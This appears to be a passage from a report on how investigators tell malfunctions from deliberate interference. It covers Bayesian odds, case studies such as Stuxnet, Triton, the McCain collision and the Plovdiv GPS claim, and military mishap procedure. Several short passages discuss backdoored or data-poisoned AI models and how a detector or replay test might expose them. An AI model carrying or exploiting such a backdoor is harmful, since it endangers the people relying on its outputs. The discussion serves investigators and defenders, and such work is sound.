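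The regulators' report of September 2010 attributed the crash mainly to the automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts. The selling program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, and it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as prices fell, according to passages quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. The report did not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) reported that other media had widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company said that perhaps 250 other investors were trading the same contract that day and that it had not intended any disruption. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), thought there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the sale began.

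In April 2015, US authorities unsealed charges against Navinder Sarao, the London trader. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, kept them far enough from the best price that nobody was likely to accept them, and cancelled nearly all of them. Traders call this spoofing too, because the orders exaggerate how many people want to sell. On the day of the crash, the program ran for more than two hours before the plunge, putting close to $200 million of pressure on the price. The CFTC alleged only that this "contributed to" the conditions behind the crash.

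Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.8 million. The plea summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* contains nothing about the crash. Someone was certainly manipulating the market, but the plea doesn't establish how much difference the manipulation made that afternoon.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They found that large orders so far from the best price had little or no effect on later prices, and that the big sale in a nervous market was enough to explain the crash. Sarao also used the program on more than 400 trading days over five years, according to the CFTC's complaint, and the market did not crash like this on the others. Spoofing was evidently not enough by itself,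 though it may have mattered on a day when somebody was also selling 75,000 contracts.

Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some trading programs watched for imbalances far from the best price and withdrew because of them. The researchers had no access to those programs and nobody can rerun the day, so they accepted that such an effect "cannot be disproven ex-post". They also noted that the regulators' 2010 reports summarised the orders in a way that did not accurately show the imbalances Sarao was later accused of creating. Readers of those reports could hardly have noticed the manipulation.

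Researchers also disagree about how much other factors contributed to the crash and the recovery. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The usual explanation for the end of the fall is the five-second trading halt. Aldrich and colleagues found that some published prices were increasingly delayed, and that the recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and those prices were first labelled "delayed". Aldrich and colleagues therefore suggest, very tentatively, that the label may have helped.

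It may be a mistake to expect the shares assigned to each cause to add up to 100 per cent. If the crash needed both the sale and the spoofing, removing either one would have prevented it. The same is true of a fratricide that needed both a jammer and a software bug.

### Bayes' rule

Investigators can still say how probable interference is, even when they can't divide up the blame. Bayes' rule tells them how to update that probability, and it is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

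odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The probability before the evidence is called the *prior*. Dividing odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability. If 2 per cent of the models that Bulut's detector checks have a backdoor, the prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. A flag multiplies these odds by the detector's ratio of 39, which gives about 0.8, or a probability of 44 per cent, so even with this strong evidence a flagged model is more likely to be clean than not.

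In a hypothetical case, a drone with an AI navigation model veers off course and attacks a friendly position. Before looking at the details, investigators put the chance of interference at 2 per cent. The way the drone veered is three times as likely under interference as under malfunction. Investigators then learn that a second drone with the same model failed at the same moment, and later that a separate receiver nearby had recorded false satellite signals.

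| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of interference, from a 2% prior | From a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 2% | 20% |
| The way the drone veered | 3 | 6% | 43% |
| A second drone failed at the same moment | 3 | 16% | 69% |
| A separate receiver recorded false signals | 20 | 79% | 98% |

The second failure is the easiest piece of evidence to misjudge. Suppose that interference with one drone would affect the other 90 per cent of the time. If malfunctions in the two drones were independent, and the second had a 1 per cent chance of failing at the same time, the likelihood ratio would be 90 and the probability of interference would rise from 6 to 85 per cent. But the drones share a model, so whatever confused one may well have confused the other. If that happens in 30 per cent of malfunctions, the ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to 16 per cent. An investigator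 who forgot about the shared model would be fairly confident of an attack when a malfunction was still about five times as likely.

Multiplying the ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the cause. If investigators knew the cause was a malfunction, the way the first drone veered should not change the probability of the second failure, and the same must hold if they knew it was interference. Evidence often doesn't meet this condition. If the second drone's failure only repeats the first symptom, its ratio should be much less than 3, and five news reports based on one official should count as one. When pieces of evidence are connected, investigators have to estimate how likely each one is given both the cause and the evidence they have already counted.

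The receiver is valuable because it shares neither the drones' model nor their antennas. Its ratio is 20 rather than 1,000 because a friendly unit's equipment or a fault in the receiver can also produce false signals.

### Where the prior comes from

In the example, raising the prior from 2 to 20 per cent multiplies the odds by about 12, more than the first two pieces of evidence combined. Good base rates are scarce. Perrow cites a count by Rahman, Beznosov and Marti, who found 347 well-documented failures that affected critical infrastructure, such as power, banking and air transport, between 1994 and 2005. A quarter came from hardware faults, overload or natural forces, and the rest involved software, including break-ins by hackers. Most were unintentional.

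This supports a low prior for a civilian system in peacetime, but not a specific figure such as 2 per cent. The data came from an online forum where volunteers collected reports, and Perrow mentions an estimate that 80 per cent of failures are never reported. Firms also have reasons to hide break-ins, and any attack successfully disguised as a malfunction would have been counted as one.

The prior also depends on which incidents are used for comparison. In the published version of the paper, Perrow (2011) cites an estimate that 70 per cent of cybersecurity incidents are inadvertent, which would make 30 per cent deliberate. With that as the prior, the first two items in the example would already give a probability of 79 per cent. But 30 per cent is probably too high a prior for foreign interference, because most of those deliberate incidents were presumably the work of criminals or disgruntled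 employees, and an incident gets into a cybersecurity database partly because somebody suspects an attack.

Where the records exist, it is better to compare rates. If enemies cause *a* failures of a certain kind per month and malfunctions cause *m*, the prior probability that an enemy caused any one of them is *a*/(*a* + *m*). The *Gettysburg*'s log showed eleven malfunctions a day. If an enemy had also disrupted the ship's IFF once every ten days, the chance that any given fault was the enemy's work would have been less than 1 per cent. If the Navy had cut the malfunctions to one every ten days, the chance would have been 50 per cent. Reliable equipment therefore makes interference easier to recognise.

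The prior probability of interference is higher in wartime because the enemy has a motive, has transmitters within range and no longer needs to avoid starting a war. If a drone loses its satellite signal near the front in Ukraine, jamming is surely the first thing to suspect. But malfunctions also become more common in war, because crews get tired and armies field software before they have finished testing it, so the prior rises less than the number of attacks does. A high prior for jamming also doesn't justify a high prior for methods with few documented military cases, such as data poisoning.

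Officials may also choose a prior that suits them, since a government whose drone has hit an ally would rather blame enemy jamming. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the prior before they see the evidence, or by reporting the result for several priors, as in the table. If the conclusion is the same for all of them, investigators don't need to agree on which prior is right.

### When to act

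How probable interference must be before a government acts on it depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed attack, and let *p* be the probability of interference. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and treating the incident as a malfunction has an expected cost of *pM*. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

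If a false accusation would be three times as harmful as a missed attack, the threshold for making an accusation is a 75 per cent probability of attack. The example reaches that threshold only with the receiver's recording. Without it, a 20 per cent prior leads to a probability of 69 per cent, which is slightly too low.

The same rule gives a different threshold for each action. Grounding the drones for a day does little harm if nobody attacked them. If leaving sabotaged drones in service would be 19 times as harmful as grounding healthy ones, the commander should ground them once the probability of sabotage exceeds 5 per cent, and the way the first drone veered is enough evidence to put it above that. A commander can therefore be right to ground the fleet even when the evidence is too weak for the government to accuse anyone.

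People who disagree about whether to accuse a state may agree on the probability of an attack but not on *F* and *M*, which nobody can measure precisely. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the receiver would record false signals in 80 per cent of attacks and 4 per cent of malfunctions, which gives the ratio of 20. A recording without false signals would have a ratio of about 0.2 (0.20/0.96). An officer who puts the probability of an attack at 16 per cent and can wait for the recording will end up at either 79 or about 4 per cent. With a threshold of 75 per cent, only the first would justify an accusation.

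## Failures mistaken for attacks, and attacks mistaken for failures

Investigators seldom have likelihood ratios, and they have made both kinds of mistake. Engineers at a nuclear plant in Iran and a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia mistook sabotage for faulty equipment. Officials in Illinois mistook a burnt-out pump for a Russian attack, and many people suspected hackers when an American destroyer turned into the path of a tanker. When a European leader's aircraft had trouble with its satellite navigation, officials blamed jamming, then withdrew most of that claim within four days.

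### Natanz

In late 2009 and early 2010, centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, were breaking unusually often, although the readings in the control room looked normal. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency saw that workers had removed about a thousand of the nearly nine thousand machines.

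The obvious explanation was that the centrifuges, an old and unreliable design, were breaking down on their own. Iran's engineers were used to replacing up to a tenth of them every year, and had now lost roughly a normal year's worth in a few months. In 2012, American officials, who had some interest in making the operation sound clever, told David Sanger of The New York Times that the attackers had relied on this history of breakdowns, expecting the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. By the officials' account, Iran dismissed some staff, but its engineers also shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to look for sabotage. They posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw, because they no longer trusted their instruments.

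The instruments were wrong. A computer worm called Stuxnet had reached the industrial controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. The security company Symantec later worked out the attack sequence from the code. The worm raised the motors' frequency from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, waited 27 days, slowed the motors almost to a stop for 50 minutes, and began again after another wait. Meanwhile it played back readings it had recorded during normal operation. The gaps of almost a month made it very hard to connect a breakage with anything that had happened in the plant that day.

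There is no public sign that anyone at Natanz worked out why the centrifuges were failing. In June 2010 a small Belarusian antivirus company found the worm while examining a computer in Iran that kept restarting. By then the worm had spread far beyond its target. That November, Symantec established that the code acted only on motor drives running at speeds suitable for centrifuges, and within weeks Iran's president admitted that software had damaged some centrifuges. The speed-changing version dated from June 2009, a year before the company found the worm and 17 months before Iran acknowledged the damage. E&E News, an American energy news service, calls the worm "U.S.-deployed". Most accounts also name Israel, though neither government has officially admitted a role.

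### Petro Rabigh

On a Saturday in June 2017, a safety device shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The device, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, was designed to stop the process automatically when it detected dangerous conditions. But everything in the plant seemed to be working normally.

Schneider's specialists treated the device as faulty. They tested it on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. An MIT Technology Review article that InfoSec News circulated says the outage was wrongly blamed on a "mechanical glitch". That was a reasonable guess at the time, because a safety device that trips for no visible reason usually has a fault, and hardly anyone had heard of malware that could take over a safety system.

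On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped. (Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* gives the date as 7 August.) The engineers in the control room again saw nothing wrong on their screens, but this time their colleagues searched more widely. They found unusual traffic between the office network and the operational workstations, which the plant normally kept separate. Saudi Aramco, which owned more than a third of the company, sent a team to investigate. At first the team could not rule out a malicious insider, but it soon found the files of the malware that became known as Triton.

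The attackers had infected at least six safety controllers. Triton let them rewrite the controllers' code, so the devices might have done nothing in a real emergency. E&E News's sources thought the attackers had meant to keep this access for later and had caused the shutdown by accident. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a controller stopped the plant because a check on its code had failed. If the attackers had written better software, there would have been no outage to investigate until they chose to cause one. Investigators might then have faced an explosion at a plant whose safety equipment appeared to have malfunctioned.

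It took about two months from the first shutdown to find the malware, and much longer to name a culprit. Iran looked like the prime suspect because it was an enemy of Saudi Arabia, and a hacking group with links to its government had probed the plant's networks. But in October 2018 the security company FireEye, which Petro Rabigh had hired, attributed the intrusion with "high confidence" to a state research institute in Moscow. Its evidence included an internet address, registered to the institute, that someone had used to read about Triton, though FireEye conceded that it had no specific evidence of who had written the malware. Russia was on good terms with Saudi Arabia at the time, so anyone reasoning from motive would have picked the wrong country. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, and American prosecutors unsealed charges against one of its employees in 2022.

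### The Illinois water pump

On 8 November 2011, a water district near Springfield, Illinois, called in a computer repairman after a pump failed. He checked the pump control system's logs and found that someone had connected to it from a Russian internet address in June. The district reported this to the Environmental Protection Agency "out of an abundance of caution", and the news reached the state's *fusion center*, an office where state police and federal agencies share intelligence.

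Two days later the fusion center issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It claimed that the intruder had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. According to Control Global's *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011), the report also mentioned "minor glitches" over the previous two to three months. Somebody leaked the report, and dozens of news stories presented the pump as the first piece of American infrastructure that hackers had destroyed.

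The log showed a username next to the Russian address. It belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped to set up the system, and whoever wrote the report assumed that hackers had stolen his password. Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, reports that Mimlitz had logged in himself. He was on a family holiday in Russia in June when the district rang to ask him to look at some data. When he later heard about the hacker on the news, he checked his phone records and realised the login was his own, and he said he could have cleared up the mistake with one phone call.

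Mimlitz could also explain the pump failure and the glitches. The logs showed no sign that anyone had switched the system on and off, and they recorded an electrical or mechanical fault in the pump. The glitches came from changes that another contractor had made to an old computer about a year earlier. ICS-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial systems, learned of the report on 16 November and sent people to the site. A week later, 13 days after the false report, *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) announced that ICS-CERT and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion.

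The team could reject the attack while it was still working out why the pump had failed, because the case for an attack depended almost entirely on the login, which was weak evidence even before Mimlitz explained it. The repairman was looking through months of records for anything odd, rather than testing a prediction. Suppose the records held 100 independent opportunities for something innocent to look suspicious, each with a 2 per cent chance. The probability of finding at least one suspicious item would then be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, without any attack. Even if a real attack always left a trace, finding "something suspicious" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15 (1/0.87). The five months between the login and the failure further weakened the connection.

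Homeland Security publicly blamed the fusion center. But the following year, Zetter (2012) reported in *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’* that the department had issued its own false report.

An official who saw such a login today would have more reason to worry. In July 2026, a wave of cyberattacks disrupted dozens of water utilities in Minnesota, and an industry memo linked them to Iran, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026). These attacks raise the prior probability of an attack, but they do much less to strengthen the login as evidence of one, because small utilities still depend on remote access. It lets a few employees monitor distant pumps and lets vendors diagnose equipment without visiting every site (Fortune, 2026). A contractor's login from an unexpected country is still likely to come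 from a contractor on holiday, and someone should still call him to check.

### USS *John S. McCain*

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait when its helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The ship swung left into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died. Another American destroyer, USS *Fitzgerald*, had collided with a container ship two months earlier.

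People began to speculate about a cyberattack almost at once. The head of the Navy, Admiral John Richardson, tweeted that there were "no indications right now" of one but that the review would consider all possibilities (The Washington Times, 2017). In *Why Are Our Ships Crashing?*, Demchak, Patton and Tangredi (2017) thought that two such rare collisions so close together did not look like normal accidents, and that an insider might have, knowingly or not, introduced malicious software into the ships' navigation and steering systems. They presented this as a thought experiment, alongside more ordinary explanations such as tired crews and poor training.

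The coincidence of two destroyer collisions was weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. Both ships belonged to the same fleet in the western Pacific. *Machine Failing* describes ships there as short of staff, with crews working long shifts without enough rest. Collisions with a shared cause tend to cluster, as do failures in drones that carry the same model.

The Navy sent a team to look for signs of an attack, the first time it had done so after an accident at sea. Within three days, officials told reporters that the team had found no indication that anyone had tampered with the ship's controls. RNT Foundation's *Navy* (2017), which reprinted the story, pointed out that this did not rule out an attack on the tanker. The team was still collecting data in mid-September. Vice Admiral Jan Tighe, the director of naval intelligence, expected the work to take weeks or months, depending on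 "if we find anything we cannot explain" (*McCain Collision Investigation a Test Case for Navy Cyber Experts* (2017)).

A team like this has trouble proving that no attack happened. Zachary Staples, who represented the Navy's engineers in the inquiry, later wrote with Sullivan in *Cyberphysical Forensics* that the Navy lacked the basic tools to answer the question "were we hacked or did we break it?" Investigators had no record of what the ship's network traffic and software normally looked like, so they could not easily tell what was abnormal. Parts of the network are also likely to be switched off or destroyed after a collision. The team's failure to find an attack was therefore only moderate evidence that there hadn't been one.

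The steering records provided much better evidence. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, reconstructs the minutes before the impact.

- **4.36 a.m.** The captain ordered the steering into backup manual mode. In this mode, any steering station could take control without permission from the station that had it.
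- **About 5.20.** The captain had noticed the helmsman struggling to steer and work the throttles together, so he ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the throttles.
- **About 5.21.** The helmsman reported that he couldn't steer.
- **About 5.22.** The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but at first the crew slowed only the left propeller, which pushed the ship further left.
- **5.23.** Control of the steering passed back and forth between the bridge and an emergency station at the stern. The crew at the stern tested the rudder by turning it 33 degrees to the left, then turned it to the right and nearly stopped the swing.
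- **Just before 5.24.** The tanker hit.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a sailor had accidentally transferred control of the steering to the next console while transferring the throttles. The helmsman's wheel had stopped working because the other console was in control. The crew could have steered the ship at any time, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. PassageMaker also lists the board's finding that no electrical, mechanical or hydraulic part of the steering had contributed to the accident.

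An intruder who seized the steering would have presented the helmsman with the same symptoms, a wheel that did not respond and a ship that turned by itself. Investigators could tell the difference because the ship's records showed which console had control and when. Some evidence also came from outside the ship. The tanker's master saved the data from its voyage recorder two minutes after the impact. Singapore's shore radar, which had tracked both vessels, showed the tanker on a nearly steady course and speed from 4.50 until the collision, which rules out the theory that someone had hacked the tanker.

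The US Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* appeared on 1 November 2017, ten weeks after the McCain's collision. By then cyberattack was no longer a serious explanation, but investigators still disagreed about whose mistake it was. The Navy at first blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. In 2019 the NTSB put the main blame on the Navy's oversight of the ship, which had led to poor training and procedures (*Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*). It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. *Machine Failing* adds that the captain had got used to backup mode partly because he couldn't understand some of the automated functions, and that operators regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

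### Ursula von der Leyen's flight

On 31 August 2025, a chartered jet was taking Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, from Warsaw to Plovdiv, Bulgaria. As they prepared to land, the pilots reported an "issue with GPS". They asked to use the airport's instrument landing system, which guides aircraft down with radio beams from the ground, and landed safely.

The day after the European Commission president's flight, a Commission spokeswoman told reporters, "We can confirm there was GPS jamming," and said the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia (Bahgat (2025), *EU chief plane hit by suspected Russian GPS jamming*). Bulgaria's government confirmed that something had "neutralised" the satellite signal, according to SpaceDaily. News agencies soon reported a suspected Russian operation (McNeil (2025), *Russia suspected of jamming navigation on European Commission president’s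 plane, official says*), and the Financial Times wrote that the jet had circled for an hour and landed with the help of paper maps.

The aircraft's own transmissions were evidence against this. Aircraft broadcast their position along with codes for the quality of their satellite navigation data, and volunteers collect these broadcasts for tracking sites. Flightradar24's *Ursula von der Leyen's flight to Plovdiv* found that the flight took only a few minutes longer than it should have, and that the jet had not circled for an hour. The signal integrity code stayed at 8, which is good, all the way from Warsaw. The accuracy code stayed at 10, which means a 95 per cent chance that the aircraft was within 10 metres of its reported position.

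Flightradar24 could check that these codes drop during jamming, because the same jet had flown through interference near the Gulf of Riga the day before and both codes had fallen to zero for about 11 minutes. Suppose an official had put the chance of jamming over Plovdiv at 60 per cent before seeing any data. Suppose also that both codes would stay normal 5 per cent of the time under jamming bad enough to spoil the approach, and 80 per cent of the time under an equipment fault. Normal codes would then be 16 times as likely with a fault as with jamming, and the probability of jamming would fall to about 9 per cent. The inputs are guesses, but jamming would remain the less likely explanation even if the ratio were only 2 to 1.

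On 4 September, Bulgaria's deputy prime minister said that civilian and military records contained "not a single fact" supporting the claim of jamming. A few hours later the prime minister agreed there was no evidence at present, but said jamming was still possible. He ordered the aviation authority to ask the airline to check the aircraft's instruments and computers. Flightradar24 was more confident that nobody had jammed the aircraft, but it didn't know what fault the crew had encountered.

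I think a fault is the better explanation, partly because the Bulgarian government did not produce evidence for its original claim despite having every opportunity to. Some doubt remains because a jet may carry more than one satellite receiver, and the codes in its broadcasts don't necessarily describe the one the pilots were using for the approach. The Commission was also right that jamming was common in the region, as the previous day's flight had shown, but it treated a good reason to suspect jamming as confirmation that it had happened.

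### What settled the solved cases

| Case | Evidence that settled it | Where the evidence was | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | The worm's code | On a computer outside the plant | A year after the worm's release |
| Petro Rabigh | The malware's files | On the plant's network, after a second shutdown | Two months after the first shutdown |
| Illinois pump | The contractor's explanation and the pump's logs | With a man nobody had phoned | 13 days after the false report |
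| *John S. McCain* | Steering records, the tanker's recorder and shore radar | On both ships and ashore | Ten weeks after the collision |

Testing the part that failed was not enough in any of these cases. Schneider's specialists had a safety controller from a compromised plant in their laboratory in June 2017 and still missed the attack. Iran's engineers had hundreds of broken centrifuges to examine. At Petro Rabigh, the second shutdown helped mainly because it persuaded people to look elsewhere. It did not prove an attack, since a persistent fault would also have caused repeated shutdowns. At Natanz, repetition may have supported the wrong explanation, because each new breakage looked like another sign of a bad design.

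It was easier to prove an attack than to rule one out. Once analysts had Stuxnet's code, they could read what it did to the motors, which left no innocent explanation. Nobody can search every computer on a destroyer thoroughly enough to show that it never had malware, so investigators instead found a mistake that explained the ship's whole turn. Investigators in Illinois removed the only real ground for suspicion. The Plovdiv flight is still contested because Flightradar24 undermined the evidence for jamming but did not find a fault.

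Investigators corrected the Illinois report within two weeks, faster than anyone settled the other three cases. With so few cases this could be chance, but a public accusation does prompt people who know it is wrong to speak up. Mimlitz came forward because he had heard about himself on the news. Hardly anyone suspected an attack at Natanz, so no one had a similar reason to contact the plant.

### Learned models and missing cases

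None of these failures came from a model trained on data, so they bear on AI only by analogy. The analogy works well for outside evidence, since shore radar would be just as useful if a trained model had been steering the destroyer. It is weaker for evidence inside the machine. Analysts could take Stuxnet and Triton apart, and the purpose of each was fairly clear from its instructions, but a poisoned model contains no such instructions. Investigators could also see from the *McCain*'s records that control had moved from one console to another, whereas a targeting model's log might contain only an image and a wrong answer. One advantage of AI is that investigators can rerun a saved model on saved inputs as often as they like, which they could not do with the destroyer's crew.

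The sample is also biased. An attack that still passes for an accident can't appear in a list of attacks mistaken for accidents, so the known cases are the ones where the disguise failed. Stuxnet spread too widely, and Triton tripped the equipment it was supposed to control. If investigators eventually expose a share *d* of all disguised attacks, then *k* known cases imply about

*k*(1 − *d*)/*d*

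hidden ones. With two known cases, that is two hidden attacks if investigators expose half of them, and 18 if they expose a tenth. The known cases don't reveal *d*, so they can't show that hidden attacks are common, or that they are rare.

The same bias affects the times in the table. It leaves out unsolved cases because they have no end date, so a year may be quick for exposing a well-disguised attack. It also leaves out malfunctions that people still blame on an enemy. If Mimlitz had not recognised himself in the news, the pump might have stayed on lists of Russian cyberattacks for much longer.

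Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. Tighe said that the Navy had ordered no cyber investigation of the *Fitzgerald* because there had been no public speculation about a cyber threat to that ship. Yet two weeks earlier, Stars and Stripes had reported Richardson's statement that investigators had found no evidence of hacking in either collision. That was the early result of a search by specialists in the case of the *McCain*, but the Navy had sent no specialists to the *Fitzgerald*.

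## How an incident is investigated

Investigators of a military AI failure have to collect evidence for both malfunction and interference before they know which caused it, and some of that evidence disappears within an hour.

Investigators would work through roughly the steps below for the hypothetical drone that veered off course under AI navigation and attacked a friendly position. The last column lists findings that fit foreign interference and malfunction about equally well.

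| Step | Favours malfunction | Favours interference | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the wreckage and memory | A part that broke before the impact | Code that nobody on the drone's own side installed | Burnt or missing parts |
| Freeze the model and its inputs | A faulty update that friendly technicians installed | Changed weights, with no record of an update | A model identical to the released version |
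| Collect outside records | A friendly jammer on the drone's frequency | False signals from an enemy transmitter | A weak satellite signal |
| Rebuild the timeline | Errors that began before the drone came within the enemy's reach | A command that no friendly operator sent | A failure during the heaviest fighting |
| Replay the inputs | The same mistake on many ordinary inputs | A mistake that vanishes without a pattern someone added to the scene | The same mistake on the saved input |
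| Test rival explanations | The suspected fault also causes failures on a test range at home | The suspected attack also explains false positions on unrelated receivers | Both explanations fit everything |

### The first hours

The US Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) sets detailed rules for the start of an inquiry. An interim board gathers evidence for the permanent board that follows, and must keep everything "regardless of apparent relevance", lock down electronic records and have the equipment impounded. Rescuing people comes first, even if that destroys evidence.

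Under the rules, the board should also cut the power to data recorders as quickly as possible, because a recorder that stays on can overwrite useful data in as little as 30 minutes. This is good advice for an ordinary crash, but if someone may have hacked the system, cutting all the power could destroy the evidence. Some malware exists only in a computer's working memory, which is lost when the computer shuts down. Where the wiring allows it, investigators should switch off the recorder alone and copy the computer's memory before shutting that down too. This will be possible more often at a ground station than in the wreck of a drone.

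Next, investigators need an exact copy of the model, its settings and the software around it. They can check the copy with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the code. If the hash matches the one recorded when the developer released the model, nobody has changed the model since. This check would not reveal poisoned training data, because the released model had already been trained on it. A mismatch may be innocent, because engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small processor, which changes the hash. Somebody therefore has to record a new hash after each such step.

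Records from outside the drone disappear as well. The Air Force board has to secure data from other aircraft, security cameras and radar. In this case investigators would also want recordings of the radio spectrum, network logs, the positions that nearby satellite receivers reported, and the logs of friendly jammers, which are easy to forget. Armies sometimes jam their own drones by accident, which counts as a malfunction, so investigators have to locate the transmitter before they can call the jamming foreign interference. They can do this by comparing when the signal reached several receivers, but the receivers' clocks have to agree very closely because radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond.

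### Rebuilding the timeline

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 left enough data for investigators to reconstruct the last few seconds in detail. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) sets out the sequence.

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The software detected the pedestrian, but could not settle on what she was.
- **1.5 seconds:** It classified her as "other", treated her as a stationary object and slightly adjusted the car's path.
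- **1.2 seconds:** It reclassified her as a bicycle and recognised an emergency. A built-in delay of one second, meant to filter out false alarms, then stopped it from reacting.
- **0.2 seconds:** The delay ended and an alarm sounded. The software still did not brake hard, because its designers had assumed that the operator would step in.
- **0.7 seconds after impact:** The operator braked.

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, a speed at which it would cover about 57 feet during the one-second delay. Police calculated that the pedestrian needed to walk only 2.1 feet farther to be safe.

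Without this timeline, people might have concluded that the car's sensors never detected her, and engineers might have spent months improving sensors that had worked. A military timeline needs the same detail about what the sensors received, what the model output, what the vehicle did and what the operator could see. Investigators also have to align the clocks of different logs, for example by finding an event that all of them recorded. If one clock is two seconds off, a command sent in response to a drone's turn can look like its cause.

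### Replaying the inputs

If the model and its inputs were saved, investigators can rerun the failure. For a language model, they also need the random numbers it used to choose its words. If the model repeats its mistake, the cause is in the model or its inputs, and either could be faulty or sabotaged. If it does not, investigators should look for a hardware fault, altered software or a difference between the drone and the test computer.

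The most useful replays change one thing at a time. The Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) defines a cause as something "but for" which the accident would not have happened, and a replay can test that directly. The table gives two possible sets of results for a case in which investigators suspect both a false satellite signal and a bug in the navigation software.

| Replay | Case A | Case B |
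|---|---|---|
| False signal, bug present (as recorded) | Attack | Attack |
| True signal, bug present | No attack | Attack |
| False signal, bug fixed | No attack | Attack |
| True signal, bug fixed | No attack | No attack |

In case A, the drone attacks only when both problems are present, so both are causes. In case B, either problem is enough by itself. Fixing just one would not have prevented the attack, so under the Air Force's definition neither is a cause. Both would be "substantially contributing factors", a category for things that played an important role but whose removal alone would not have prevented the accident. A reader who looked only for the cause might miss that the drone had a lethal bug and that an enemy had found a way to make it attack friendly troops.

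Replays show how the software would have behaved with a true signal, but not whether a tired operator would have noticed the problem and intervened.

Before running the decisive tests, investigators should write down what each explanation predicts that the others do not. If the bug alone was enough to cause the incident, the same software should go wrong in a simulation with no enemy in it. If the signal was false, other receivers in the area should have picked it up. Written predictions make it harder to adjust a favourite theory to fit the results, and they give investigators a basis for their likelihood ratios.

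### Safety and legal investigations

An American military accident, or *mishap*, can lead to several inquiries. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), or Instruction 6055.07, requires both a safety and a legal investigation after a friendly-fire incident. Criminal, counterintelligence or cyber investigators may also investigate.

| Inquiry | Purpose | Testimony | Who sees the findings |
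|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | To prevent another accident | Investigators may promise confidentiality, and nobody may use what they learn for discipline or lawsuits | Mainly officials who need them for safety |
| Legal | To establish facts for lawsuits, discipline and the public | No such promise | The public, with redactions |
| Criminal or counterintelligence | To find a culprit, such as a saboteur or foreign agent | Prosecutors may use it | Usually only officials, unless there is a trial |
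| Cyber | To find and remove an intruder | Logs usually matter more | Usually only officials |

The Air Force calls the legal investigation an accident investigation, the Army calls it a legal accident investigation, and the Navy calls it a JAGMAN investigation. For friendly fire, the combatant commander, who runs American operations in the region, has to convene a legal investigation and decide which service's rules apply. The Air Force doesn't use its ordinary accident boards in these cases.

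An Air Force safety board normally investigates first. It then gives the accident board the facts it has collected, but not its analysis or anything a witness told it in confidence. A member of the accident board who receives that analysis or testimony usually has to leave the board. The two boards can therefore honestly reach different conclusions about the same accident, and the public sees only the accident board's report, which is written without the confidential testimony.

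Confidentiality encourages people to admit mistakes, but it could make interference harder to find. Suppose a technician tells the safety board, in confidence, about plugging a personal memory stick into the drone's ground station, and this might be the best clue in the case. The Department of Defense tells safety investigators to stop and notify the criminal investigators if they find a crime that caused the accident, but carelessness with a memory stick may not look like a crime. Even if it did, the department restricts confidential statements to safety purposes, so it isn't clear how much of the technician's account the safety investigators could share.

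An Air Force accident board can name a cause only if a preponderance of the evidence supports it, meaning that it is more likely than not. If three incompatible explanations have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the board cannot name any of them. It can still name a factor that all three share, such as the lack of any check on the drone's position before it fired.

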